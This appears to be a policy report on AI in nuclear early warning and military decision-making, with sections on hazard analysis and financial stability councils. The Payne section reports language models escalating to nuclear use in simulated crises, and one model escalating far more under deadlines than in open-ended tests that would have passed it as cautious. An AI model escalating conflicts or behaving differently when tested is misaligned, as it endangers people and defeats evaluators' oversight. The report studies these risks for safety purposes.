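This can happen outside the nuclear command system. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

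*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst working for Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off before officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

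One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) treats it as something that could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required China to use force in response to the boarding of a ship, and the fighting to escalate to nuclear use. Nothing in the public account makes either step likely. The story also rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN.

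The case is still the best public example of an AI error feeding into a major military decision. People were in control at every stage, as the promises require, and they caught the mistake, but only after forces had begun to move. Nuclear warning crews work with established procedures and specialised sensors, and would be less likely to accept one analyst's report. But the president's advisers would interpret a missile warning in light of the intelligence they had read that week, and a false report about a nuclear shipment could make an ambiguous radar track look more threatening. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

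### Targeting in Iran

AI had a much larger role in choosing targets in the same war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the data company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each target, because many teams can work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the list before the war.

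On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, and uses the strike to illustrate the danger of trusting AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The public evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the paper suggests. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir maintains that nothing shows its software was at fault. Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

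The use of AI in targeting, the pace of the campaign and the deaths at Minab are established, but it is unknown whether AI caused those deaths. If the intelligence about the building was out of date, officers working entirely by hand could have made the same mistake, though they might have had more time to notice it.

The experience transfers only partly to nuclear staffs, because nuclear planners prepare most of their targets years in advance and can review them slowly. Conventional strikes are more directly connected to nuclear risk because they can hit something with a nuclear role, the danger Acton describes for satellites. Faster targeting software may leave commanders less time to notice that a target has such a role. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out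 tasks with little supervision, and reports continuing concern about how to govern them.

### Whether people correct the machine

Human control protects against AI errors only if people reject the AI's bad advice. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such advice automation bias. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore correct advice from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people rely too much or too little on AI advice, using an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short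 course on AI could therefore make an officer's judgement worse if it raises the officer's confidence without improving their understanding.

The participants were members of the general public and faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. Military crews train for years and are held accountable for their mistakes, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for them. The shape of the curve is more likely to be similar, but there are no public data on where nuclear officers would fall on it.

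Trained crews can over-trust a machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software.

In the best-known nuclear case, the operator rejected the system's warning. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles with its highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov later explained that he did not trust the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and Petrov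 himself might have believed a more reliable system. People learn to trust a tool by seeing it succeed, so they may give the least scrutiny to the failures of a tool that is almost always right.

### When the information is accurate

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, think better information would not remove the danger. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that present AI can amplify ordinary weaknesses in human judgement and overwhelm leaders with information. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets this as preparation for an attack.

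Slovic and Lin's main concern is psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to grow with the number of victims. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the study behind their argument, used survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. As they describe it, participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could instead choose a nuclear strike on a city, which would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Support was 31.6 per cent in the group told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent, in the group told it would kill two million.

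Later the participants saw both strikes together. Only 5.1 per cent chose the larger one, but support for some nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent. The option of killing two million people made killing 100,000 look moderate. Participants had already answered once, which may have affected their second answers, so the increase is less certain than the difference between the first two groups.

This result matters for software that generates options. A tool could describe every option accurately and still make nuclear use more likely by which options it presents together. People assessing the tool who checked each casualty estimate would find no error. Members of the public answering a survey are a poor substitute for a president with military advisers, and they faced no real consequences. But a president is also a civilian and may have had little practice at this decision.

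### Payne's simulated crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, with no human players. The models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intention, which did not have to match its action.

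At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took any nuclear action, from nuclear signalling to more severe steps, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate and began only once play had reached nuclear levels. Real accidents also include orders that never arrive and weapons that fail to work. A fairer rule would probably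 have produced fewer of the worst outcomes, but the rule's bias does not explain the deliberate use of tactical weapons.

The most useful finding for AI assurance is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, it lost all four of its matches against the other models, and its median peak of escalation was 175 on Payne's scale, a little above the threshold for nuclear signalling. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and the median rose to 900, beyond the threshold for threatening strategic strikes. An evaluator who tested it only in open-ended games would have passed it as cautious. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the story as well as the time limit may have caused the change.

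These results are weak evidence of what a nuclear staff would do. Payne points out that nobody proposes to put a language model in the president's place. The games always produced a winner, and the prompts gave the models combative roles, with warnings such as "this opportunity may not come again". The study had no human players for comparison. An earlier study that Payne cites did compare language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. All three models Payne tested are now out of date.

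The results apply more directly to the use of models as advisers. Peters wants the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how conflicts escalate. Payne also sees promise in simulation, but only if researchers first establish where the models' reasoning differs from people's. A planner who asked one of these three models how an enemy would respond to a nuclear threat might conclude that enemies rarely back down.

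### How AI could make warning safer

Scharre and Depp have argued since 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks. The opportunity looks strongest in early warning, where several of the worst scares came from faulty equipment or misread data. In June 1980, for example, a failed computer chip at NORAD made displays show hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist.

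Agahi describes three ways AI might help. Software could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to dismiss tracks that are not missiles, and Northrop Grumman was developing such a product for the Space Force in 2024. A system could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. AI could also monitor the sensors and use unusual readings to recognise when a fault had caused a warning. Such a monitor might have caught the 1980 failure within seconds. It would have had more trouble with the 1983 false alarm caused by sunlight, because Petrov's satellites were working as designed.

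Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If software did in one minute what now takes analysts six, the president could have five more minutes to consult advisers or wait for radar to confirm the attack. This would work only if the saved time were reserved for deliberation. Commanders could just as easily demand an earlier decision, and the Federation of American Scientists expects pressure to do so.

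An AI tool that reduces false alarms may not make a nuclear warning system safer if operators check its output less carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system produces 100 false alarms over some period and operators miss 1 per cent of them, so that one reaches the leadership. A new AI tool cuts the false alarms to 10. If operators remain as careful as before, only 0.1 reaches the leadership on average, a tenfold improvement. If they come to trust the tool and miss 10 per cent, one still gets through on average, the same as without the tool. A test would therefore have to measure how the tool and its operators perform together, because a test of the tool alone would show the tenfold improvement in both cases.

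The case for AI is therefore strongest where people can easily check its output, as when an engineer confirms that a sensor is broken. Nobody can confirm within minutes that an enemy intends to attack, and Agahi doubts that AI understands enough of the political and military context to judge this. The people who would gain most from a fault detector may be the last to get one, if Scharre and Depp are right that nuclear uses are a low priority.

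### What builders and operators know of each other

The Nuclear Threat Initiative claims that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. It offers no survey or source for this claim, which it uses to argue for its own proposal, independent fail-safe reviews that take account of AI.

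Some evidence supports the part about builders. Nuclear procedures are secret, so most AI engineers have no legal way to learn them. Amodei's uncertainty about Minab suggests that even the head of an AI company may not know how the armed forces use its product. The part about operators is harder to assess. The PIRA Inc. essay, by a former Sandia specialist, describes nuclear specialists as paying little attention to other fields, but it reflects one person's experience and concerns climate science.

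AI and nuclear specialists do meet. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball records a July 2026 panel that included Jason Pruet of OpenAI and nuclear specialists from the Carnegie Endowment and the Arms Control Association. A collection of papers by nuclear specialists from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025) includes one on AI in nuclear command, control and communications and another on the psychology of relying on algorithms for deterrence. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter that detects when users are seeking dangerous help with nuclear technology.

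The filter is a practical achievement, but it addresses what a chatbot might tell someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. The officers who assess missile warnings do not work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, so AI companies may have learned a good deal from nuclear weapon experts without learning how a warning reaches the president.

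## A joint hazard analysis of nuclear, AI and space systems

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Nancy Leveson's method for finding conflicts between controllers before they cause an accident. Engineers can use it to examine several separately managed systems as a single system. A hypothetical case shows what this would involve for nuclear warning, AI and satellites. All its details are invented, including the standards that the three organisations have to meet.

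### The constructed case

Two nuclear-armed states are ten days into a crisis. One of them watches the other's missile fields with 24 satellites in low orbit. The operator sends six of the satellites a software update to correct a small timing error. The update passed its ground tests, but it has a flaw that appears only when a satellite is tracking an unusually large number of heat sources. Military activity during the crisis has created that many, so all six satellites restart and send nothing for 20 minutes.

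At the warning centre, an automatic monitor reports the sudden loss of several satellites, which the centre's crisis rules treat as a possible sign of attack. An AI tool combines the data from the remaining satellites. It normally rules out fires and reflected sunlight by comparing views from several angles, but many of those views are now missing. In its training data, groups of satellites stopped transmitting at the same time only in simulated attacks. The tool reports a probable missile launch.

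The duty officers now have two warnings, and they call the leaders' emergency conference. They cannot yet use ground radar to rule out an attack, because a missile takes several minutes to rise above a radar's horizon. If the leaders wait, the radars will detect nothing, the satellites will come back online and the conference will end. If they raise the nuclear alert before then, the other side may notice and raise its own.

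All three organisations have met their standards. The operator had to test the update, install it on no more than a quarter of the satellites at once and restore full service within 30 minutes. The AI evaluator had tried the tool on 10,000 recorded and simulated situations, some with one or two satellites missing at random, and found its errors within the limit. The nuclear staff had to call the conference as soon as two indicators agreed, and to leave any decision about weapons to the country's leader.

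Each standard depended on an assumption about someone else's work. The operator assumed that a 20-minute gap was harmless, and the evaluator assumed that satellites would go silent together only in an attack. The nuclear staff assumed that two indicators were separate pieces of evidence.

Parts of the case have precedents. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair on American practice during the Cold War. NORAD worried so much about sabotage and jamming that, in a nuclear crisis, it would have counted an unexplained sensor outage as evidence of an attack. That rule may have changed since. Faulty updates can also disable many machines at once, as in July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

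The AI tool is the least certain part. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its command systems relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming data, and aims to integrate nuclear command. This makes such a tool plausible but does not show one is in use. None of the past false alarms that Barrett and colleagues list involved AI. The closest parallel is the Moorestown alarm of October 1962, but it involved only two domains, space tracking and missile warning.

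### STPA step by step

Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, ask how each could fail and combine the answers. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this misses accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When Washington State ferries carried these cars, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. Nothing had broken down, but the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks.

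An STPA team begins by listing the losses it wants to prevent. In the constructed case these are a nuclear war started by mistake and a real attack that leaders learn of too late. The team then defines the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Two are enough here:

- Leaders receive a report of a probable attack when no attack is under way.
- The warning system cannot see the other side's missile fields, and the people interpreting its reports do not know why.

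Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint. For the second hazard, the constraint is that anyone who interprets a gap in coverage must know what caused it, or know that the cause is still unknown.

The team also has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. A satellite operator following this advice alone would leave out the AI tool and the leaders' conference, and might never list a 20-minute gap as a hazard. A joint analysis therefore needs a sponsor with authority over all three organisations.

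The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that a controller may be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent. Each controller bases its actions on a process model, its picture of the thing it controls, and that picture can be wrong.

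In the constructed case, the leader is at the top of the diagram and commands the nuclear forces. Feedback from the satellites reaches the leader through the AI tool and the warning staff. The operator, off to one side, sends commands to the same satellites and can see that they are restarting, but no arrow runs from the operator to the tool or the warning staff. Leveson and Thomas observe that drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, as it would be in this case.

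In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: a controller may fail to give it, give it when it would cause harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The following list applies these four categories to two commands in the case.

| How the command is unsafe | Operator installs an update | Leader raises the nuclear alert |
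|---|---|---|
| Not given | A known fault is causing false detections, and the operator does not install the fix | A real attack is under way, and the leader does not raise the alert |
| Given when harmful | The operator updates satellites that the warning staff need at that moment | The leader raises the alert when no attack is under way |
| Wrong time or order | The operator installs the update before the warning staff know to expect a gap | The leader raises the alert on a false warning before radar could contradict it |
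| Too short or too long | Does not apply to a single command | The leader keeps forces on high alert after the satellites return and show no missiles |

The first two entries for the operator conflict, because a ban on updates during a crisis would have prevented the outage but would also leave known faults in place when a false detection is most dangerous. STPA assumes the worst case, so the team cannot drop an entry just because a safeguard such as the radars exists. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) predicts that errors of timing and duration will be especially hard to manage with AI, which can act much faster than the people supervising it.

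The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about. Causes include broken equipment, a bad decision rule, an unsafe command from another controller and a mistaken process model. If the leader raises the alert when there is no attack, the likely reason is a mistaken picture of events. The team might write three loss scenarios:

- The operator has no channel for telling the warning staff or the AI tool about the update.
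- The operator sends a notice, but it goes by ordinary message and arrives after the tool's alert, which travels on a dedicated line.
- The notice arrives in time, but the rules still count the outage and the tool's alert as two indicators.

Each scenario has a possible remedy. The operator could wait for the warning staff to acknowledge a notice before installing anything, and the staff could count the two alarms as one until a radar confirms them. For the tool, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers the constraint that a system must detect when an AI model's abilities or autonomy outgrow its safeguards, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The evaluator tested the tool with at most two satellites missing, so engineers could make it show only raw detections when more than two are missing.

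Leveson (2019) would go further and remove the tool. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* credits the absence of catastrophe mostly to conservative engineering and argues for keeping AI out of nuclear command because nobody can provide enough assurance that it is safe. Removing the tool would eliminate one of the two alarms, but it would not change the rule that treats an outage as a sign of attack, which existed long before such tools.

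### Two alarms with one cause

Some arithmetic shows how much the third scenario matters. Suppose that in any eight-hour watch the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000. The outage monitor and the AI tool each have a 0.9 chance of sounding in a real attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sounding falsely. If the alarms are independent, the chance of an attack when both sound is:

(0.00001 × 0.9²) / (0.00001 × 0.9² + 0.99999 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.89

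One alarm would raise the chance of an attack to only about 0.9 per cent. The second raises it to 89 per cent because two independent false alarms in the same watch are so unlikely.

Now suppose that a shared fault, such as the update, sets off both alarms with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance of a double false alarm rises from 0.000001 to about 0.000101, and the chance of an attack becomes:

0.0000081 / (0.0000081 + 0.000101) ≈ 0.07

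There are about 1,100 eight-hour watches in a year, so staff who believed the alarms were independent would expect both to sound falsely about once in 900 years. It would actually happen about once in nine years. Staff could not ignore a 7 per cent chance of nuclear attack, but they would have much more reason to wait for the radars than if the chance were 89 per cent.

Making each alarm more accurate, which AI might do according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), would make staff more confident in a double alarm without making it much better evidence of an attack. If each alarm's independent false alarms became ten times rarer, staff who ignored the shared fault would calculate a 99.9 per cent chance of attack when both sounded. The true figure would still be between 7 and 8 per cent.

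The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarms. If a crisis raises that chance a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the shared fault stays the same, two alarms mean an 89 per cent chance of attack. But a crisis may also make the fault more likely, because operators hurry their updates and satellites have more to track. If the chance of the fault also rises a hundredfold, the chance of attack falls back to between 7 and 8 per cent.

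No single domain measures the shared fault, because its probability depends on facts that different organisations hold. In any watch, there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance that an update silences several satellites together and a 1 in 10 chance that such an outage sets off both alarms, which gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of the whole sequence. The operator could estimate the first number from its maintenance records. Estimating the second would require running the AI tool on the operator's outage patterns, which the evaluator has never seen. Only the nuclear staff know that their rules treat the two alarms as separate evidence, as commanders might have treated the three channels at Thule. The shared fault would come under failed assumptions in the bound on total risk, and the domains' own figures leave those out.

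Measuring the rate of the shared fault from experience would take too long. With the original 1 in 100,000 chance of attack, two alarms would make an attack more likely than not only if the shared fault occurred in fewer than about 1 in 140,000 watches. Demonstrating that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 420,000 watches without such a fault, or nearly 400 years. Engineers would have to make the alarms independent by design, for example by not feeding the outage monitor's output into the tool and by requiring confirmation from a radar that shares no software with either.

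### The Barrett, Baum and Hostetler model

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false warning. They used a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and traces the combinations of conditions that could produce it. If any one of several events would be enough to cause the unwanted event, the analyst adds their rates. If an event would cause it only when certain barriers also fail, the analyst multiplies that event's rate by the probability of each failure.

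The model's barriers are the steps in the American warning procedure. If one type of sensor detects a possible attack, operators examine the data in a Missile Display Conference. If a second type confirms it, a Threat Assessment Conference follows. If the evidence still looks convincing, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president. In a crisis, the model also treats a first-level alarm as serious if nobody resolves it in time. It includes one further source of false warning, a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

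The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If alarms of kind i occur x_i times a year, and p_i is the chance that all the barriers against them fail, then:

yearly rate of mistaken launch, x = sum of x_i × p_i

chance of at least one in a year = 1 − e^(−x)

The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when leaders must decide depends strongly on how much time they have. If operators take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders must decide within w minutes, that chance is e^(−w/y). The model's most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes, which gives a chance of about 1 per cent for a leader who has 16 minutes and 37 per cent for one who has 3.5.

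The data are old and sparse. From 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. It is not known to have ever held a Missile Attack Conference. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian systems worked in roughly the same way, and that a crisis comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would most likely occur once in 50 years.

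They ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. Their preprint gives these results, though it warns that the published version "differs significantly":

| Assumption about calm periods | Mean yearly chance | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false warning | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would never launch on a false warning | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

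The first range spans a factor of 350 and the second a factor of 5,000, partly because nobody knows how a leader would respond to a convincing false warning. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) shows that, for a crisis, the model treats every probability of launch from 0 to 1 as equally likely, for an average of one half. For calm periods it relies on a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and the average is one third. These averages reflect how little is known, and real leaders may be far more cautious.

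The modelled systems had been in place for 37 years without a mistaken launch, but that record can rule out only the highest estimates of the yearly risk. If the chance of a mistaken launch had been 2 per cent a year, there would still have been a 47 per cent chance of none in 37 years (0.98^37 ≈ 0.47).

The model does not cover the constructed case. Barrett and colleagues assume that most of its inputs are uncorrelated and that false alarms do not cluster in crises, but in the constructed case the crisis itself triggers the flaw in the update. They acknowledge that the failures they left out could make their estimate too low, and that some of their inputs are probably too high.

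The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting war. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median in the first row would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, because leaders would have longer to decide. The extra time would also help against faults that no one thought to include in the model. In the constructed case, it would allow radar data or the satellite operator to correct the mistake.

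### Whether STPA finds what fault trees miss

Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method, so this is not independent evidence. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) explains that fault trees and STPA differ in principle. Both are used to find routes to an accident, but STPA also covers routes on which nothing fails.

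The closest real precedent for a joint analysis is from 2005, when the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways its new defence system might launch an interceptor by mistake. The system combined radars, ships, command software and interceptors, many of them developed separately and each with its own safety programme. Leveson describes the findings using a fictional version of the system, because the real design is secret. Two of the scenarios could occur without any component failing. In one, operators had switched off every option for marking old radar tracks as inactive, so an accidental command could prepare a launcher to fire with no threat present. In the other, an order to stand down could arrive before the earlier order to prepare, because the two travelled on different channels, and the launcher would stay ready to fire.

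These flaws are serious, and the second resembles the late maintenance notice in the constructed case. But one agency was responsible for the whole missile defence system and could give the analysts access to it. The account also does not show that a careful fault-tree team would have missed them.

In *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) tested the method with staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civil nuclear power. Groups of two to eight people received descriptions of two real control systems from the nuclear industry. Every group found real flaws, without knowing that professional teams using standard methods had overlooked flaws in both systems or that those flaws had led to incidents.

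The test shows that people with modest training can use STPA to find important mistakes, but not that STPA is better than a fault tree. Older methods had already missed something in both systems, and no second set of groups repeated the exercise with a fault tree. New reviewers might have done better than the original teams with either method. The groups could also question an expert in STPA, and the lead investigator, John Thomas, co-wrote the handbook.

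A fault tree can include a shared fault once an analyst has thought of it. For example, the analyst could add "update silences several satellites" as an event and connect it to both alarms. STPA's diagrams and lists make people more likely to think of such a fault, and analysts can then use the fault tree to estimate its probability. The commission's staff considered STPA a complement to their existing probabilistic methods. NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, has drafted guidance that combines the two to deal with common-cause failures in digital control systems.

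STPA still depends on the imagination of the people using it. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but a team can still miss a situation in which a command might be unsafe, such as an update during a crisis. The commission's staff worried that the quality of an analysis would vary with the team's competence, which they had no criteria for judging.

Secrecy would limit a joint analysis more than it limited the missile defence study. Engineers at the satellite operator and the AI developer could still do part of the work without seeing nuclear warning procedures. STPA starts from an abstract diagram, so they could find the missing link between the operator and the warning staff without classified detail. They would miss the rule that counts an outage and the tool's alert as two indicators, because it exists only in the nuclear staff's procedures.

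STPA also does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. A team can rank them by severity, but that helps little here because almost every scenario could end in nuclear war. To decide which to fix first, someone would need access to all of the operator's outage records, the evaluator's test results and the nuclear staff's rules.

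## Financial stability councils after 2008

Finance has come closest to building a body that can monitor risks across separately managed organisations. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up councils to look for risks that develop in the gaps between regulators' responsibilities, and gave some councils the power to act. Economists call this macroprudential regulation, meaning oversight of the financial system as a whole, whereas traditional supervisors check one firm at a time.

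### Sound firms in a fragile system

A bank that loses money can protect itself by selling assets and repaying debt, and its supervisor will usually approve. If many banks do this at once, prices fall, and other banks that hold similar assets record losses and have to sell too. Each supervisor relies on the environment assumption that its own bank can find buyers at close to the usual price, but whether it can depends on what the other banks are doing.

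American International Group (AIG) became the standard example of a danger that lay between supervisors. State regulators oversaw the insurance companies that made up most of the group, but a separate subsidiary sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a loan or bond fails. By the end of 2007, these swaps covered more than $500 billion of assets, including about $78 billion in packages of debt heavily exposed to risky mortgages. The law did not treat the swaps as insurance, so AIG did not have to hold reserves against them. The banks that bought them recorded their risk as covered.

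Many of the contracts obliged AIG to hand over cash if the assets lost value or its own credit rating fell. The rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, and it could not meet the resulting demands for cash. The government feared that AIG's failure would bring down the banks that relied on it, and the Federal Reserve offered an $85 billion loan on 16 September. The government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion, and it later recovered all it had spent and made a profit.

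The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, was responsible for supervising the whole AIG group because AIG owned a small savings bank. Its acting director later told the Senate that the agency should have made AIG stop selling the swaps sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* describes AIG, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers as lacking "effective" regulation across each group. AIG's insurance subsidiaries also lost about $20 billion by lending out securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage bonds, which state regulators were clearly responsible for overseeing. The disaster therefore came partly from a gap between supervisors and partly from bad supervision, which a council would not necessarily have fixed.

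### Three designs

The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) began work in January 2011, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) received its legal powers in April 2013.

| | FSOC (United States) | ESRB (European Union) | FPC (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Fifteen, of whom ten vote: the Treasury Secretary (chair), eight heads of federal agencies and an insurance expert | Central bankers hold most of the votes; the heads of three EU supervisory authorities, a European commissioner and outside advisers also vote | Thirteen: six Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, five outsiders and a non-voting Treasury official |
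| Information | Member agencies share data, and a research office can demand more from companies | Supervisors must supply data, normally in a form that hides individual firms | The Bank already supervises banks and insurers, and can demand data from some other firms |
| What it can compel | It can place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision | Recipients of a recommendation must act or explain in writing why not | Two regulators must obey its directions on certain tools, such as bank capital and mortgage limits |
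| Who can overrule it | Its chair can block a designation, a court can cancel one and a later council can reverse one | Recipients can decline, if they give reasons | The Treasury and Parliament decide which tools it may use |

The American council's strongest power applies to individual companies. Using it requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, who therefore has what the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) calls an effective veto. The Secretary also sets the agenda, and climate change has moved on and off the agenda under the last three Secretaries. Only the head of each agency sits on the council, even when a bipartisan commission runs the agency.

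The council can also formally recommend stricter rules to a regulator, which must adopt them or explain its refusal. It has used this procedure once in 15 years, in 2012, for money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which investors treat almost like bank accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission had been deadlocked on the subject, and the council's intervention led it to pass new rules in 2014. But the rules did not stop investors from rushing out of some of these funds again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to support them. One of the 2014 reforms allowed a fund to restrict withdrawals when its cash ran low, which seems to have encouraged investors to withdraw early.

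The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) relies on persuasion and cannot impose fines. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets. Nearly three years later it concluded that six of them had still not done enough, and sent them formal recommendations. It can publish a warning if two-thirds of the votes support doing so, and it reports inadequate explanations for inaction to the European Parliament and the governments. Relying on persuasion lets the ESRB address national governments as easily as supervisors, because a government that would never accept its orders may accept a duty to respond to its recommendations.

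The FPC can give orders about the financial system as a whole but may not single out a named firm, which is almost the opposite of the American arrangement. Its best-known tool is a buffer of extra capital that banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. In March 2020 the FPC cut the required buffer from 1 per cent to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending. It can also make recommendations to anyone, and it publishes its view of the risks and what it is doing about them in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Half of its voting members work for the Bank, which collects the data and supervises the banks, so the FPC can coordinate more easily than a committee of rival agencies. Those officials may also share the Bank's blind spots, which is partly why the committee has five outside members.

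### Four American designations and their reversal

FSOC designated AIG and GE Capital on 8 July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and MetLife, the largest American life insurer, on 18 December 2014, according to Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017). The council spent 17 months on the last stage of MetLife's case. Its staff met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. The council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, with its insurance expert voting against.

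MetLife sued, and on 30 March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation (Collyer 2016, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*). She found two faults. First, the council had said in its 2012 guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife it assumed distress and studied only its effects. An agency may change its approach if it explains why, but the council insisted that nothing had changed. Second, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. That cost was hard to estimate because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules for designated insurers.

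Collyer did not find that MetLife was safe. The council could have met her first objection by admitting that it had changed its method and explaining why. Her second objection is more fundamental because it requires a body concerned with rare disasters to show that preventing them is worth the cost.

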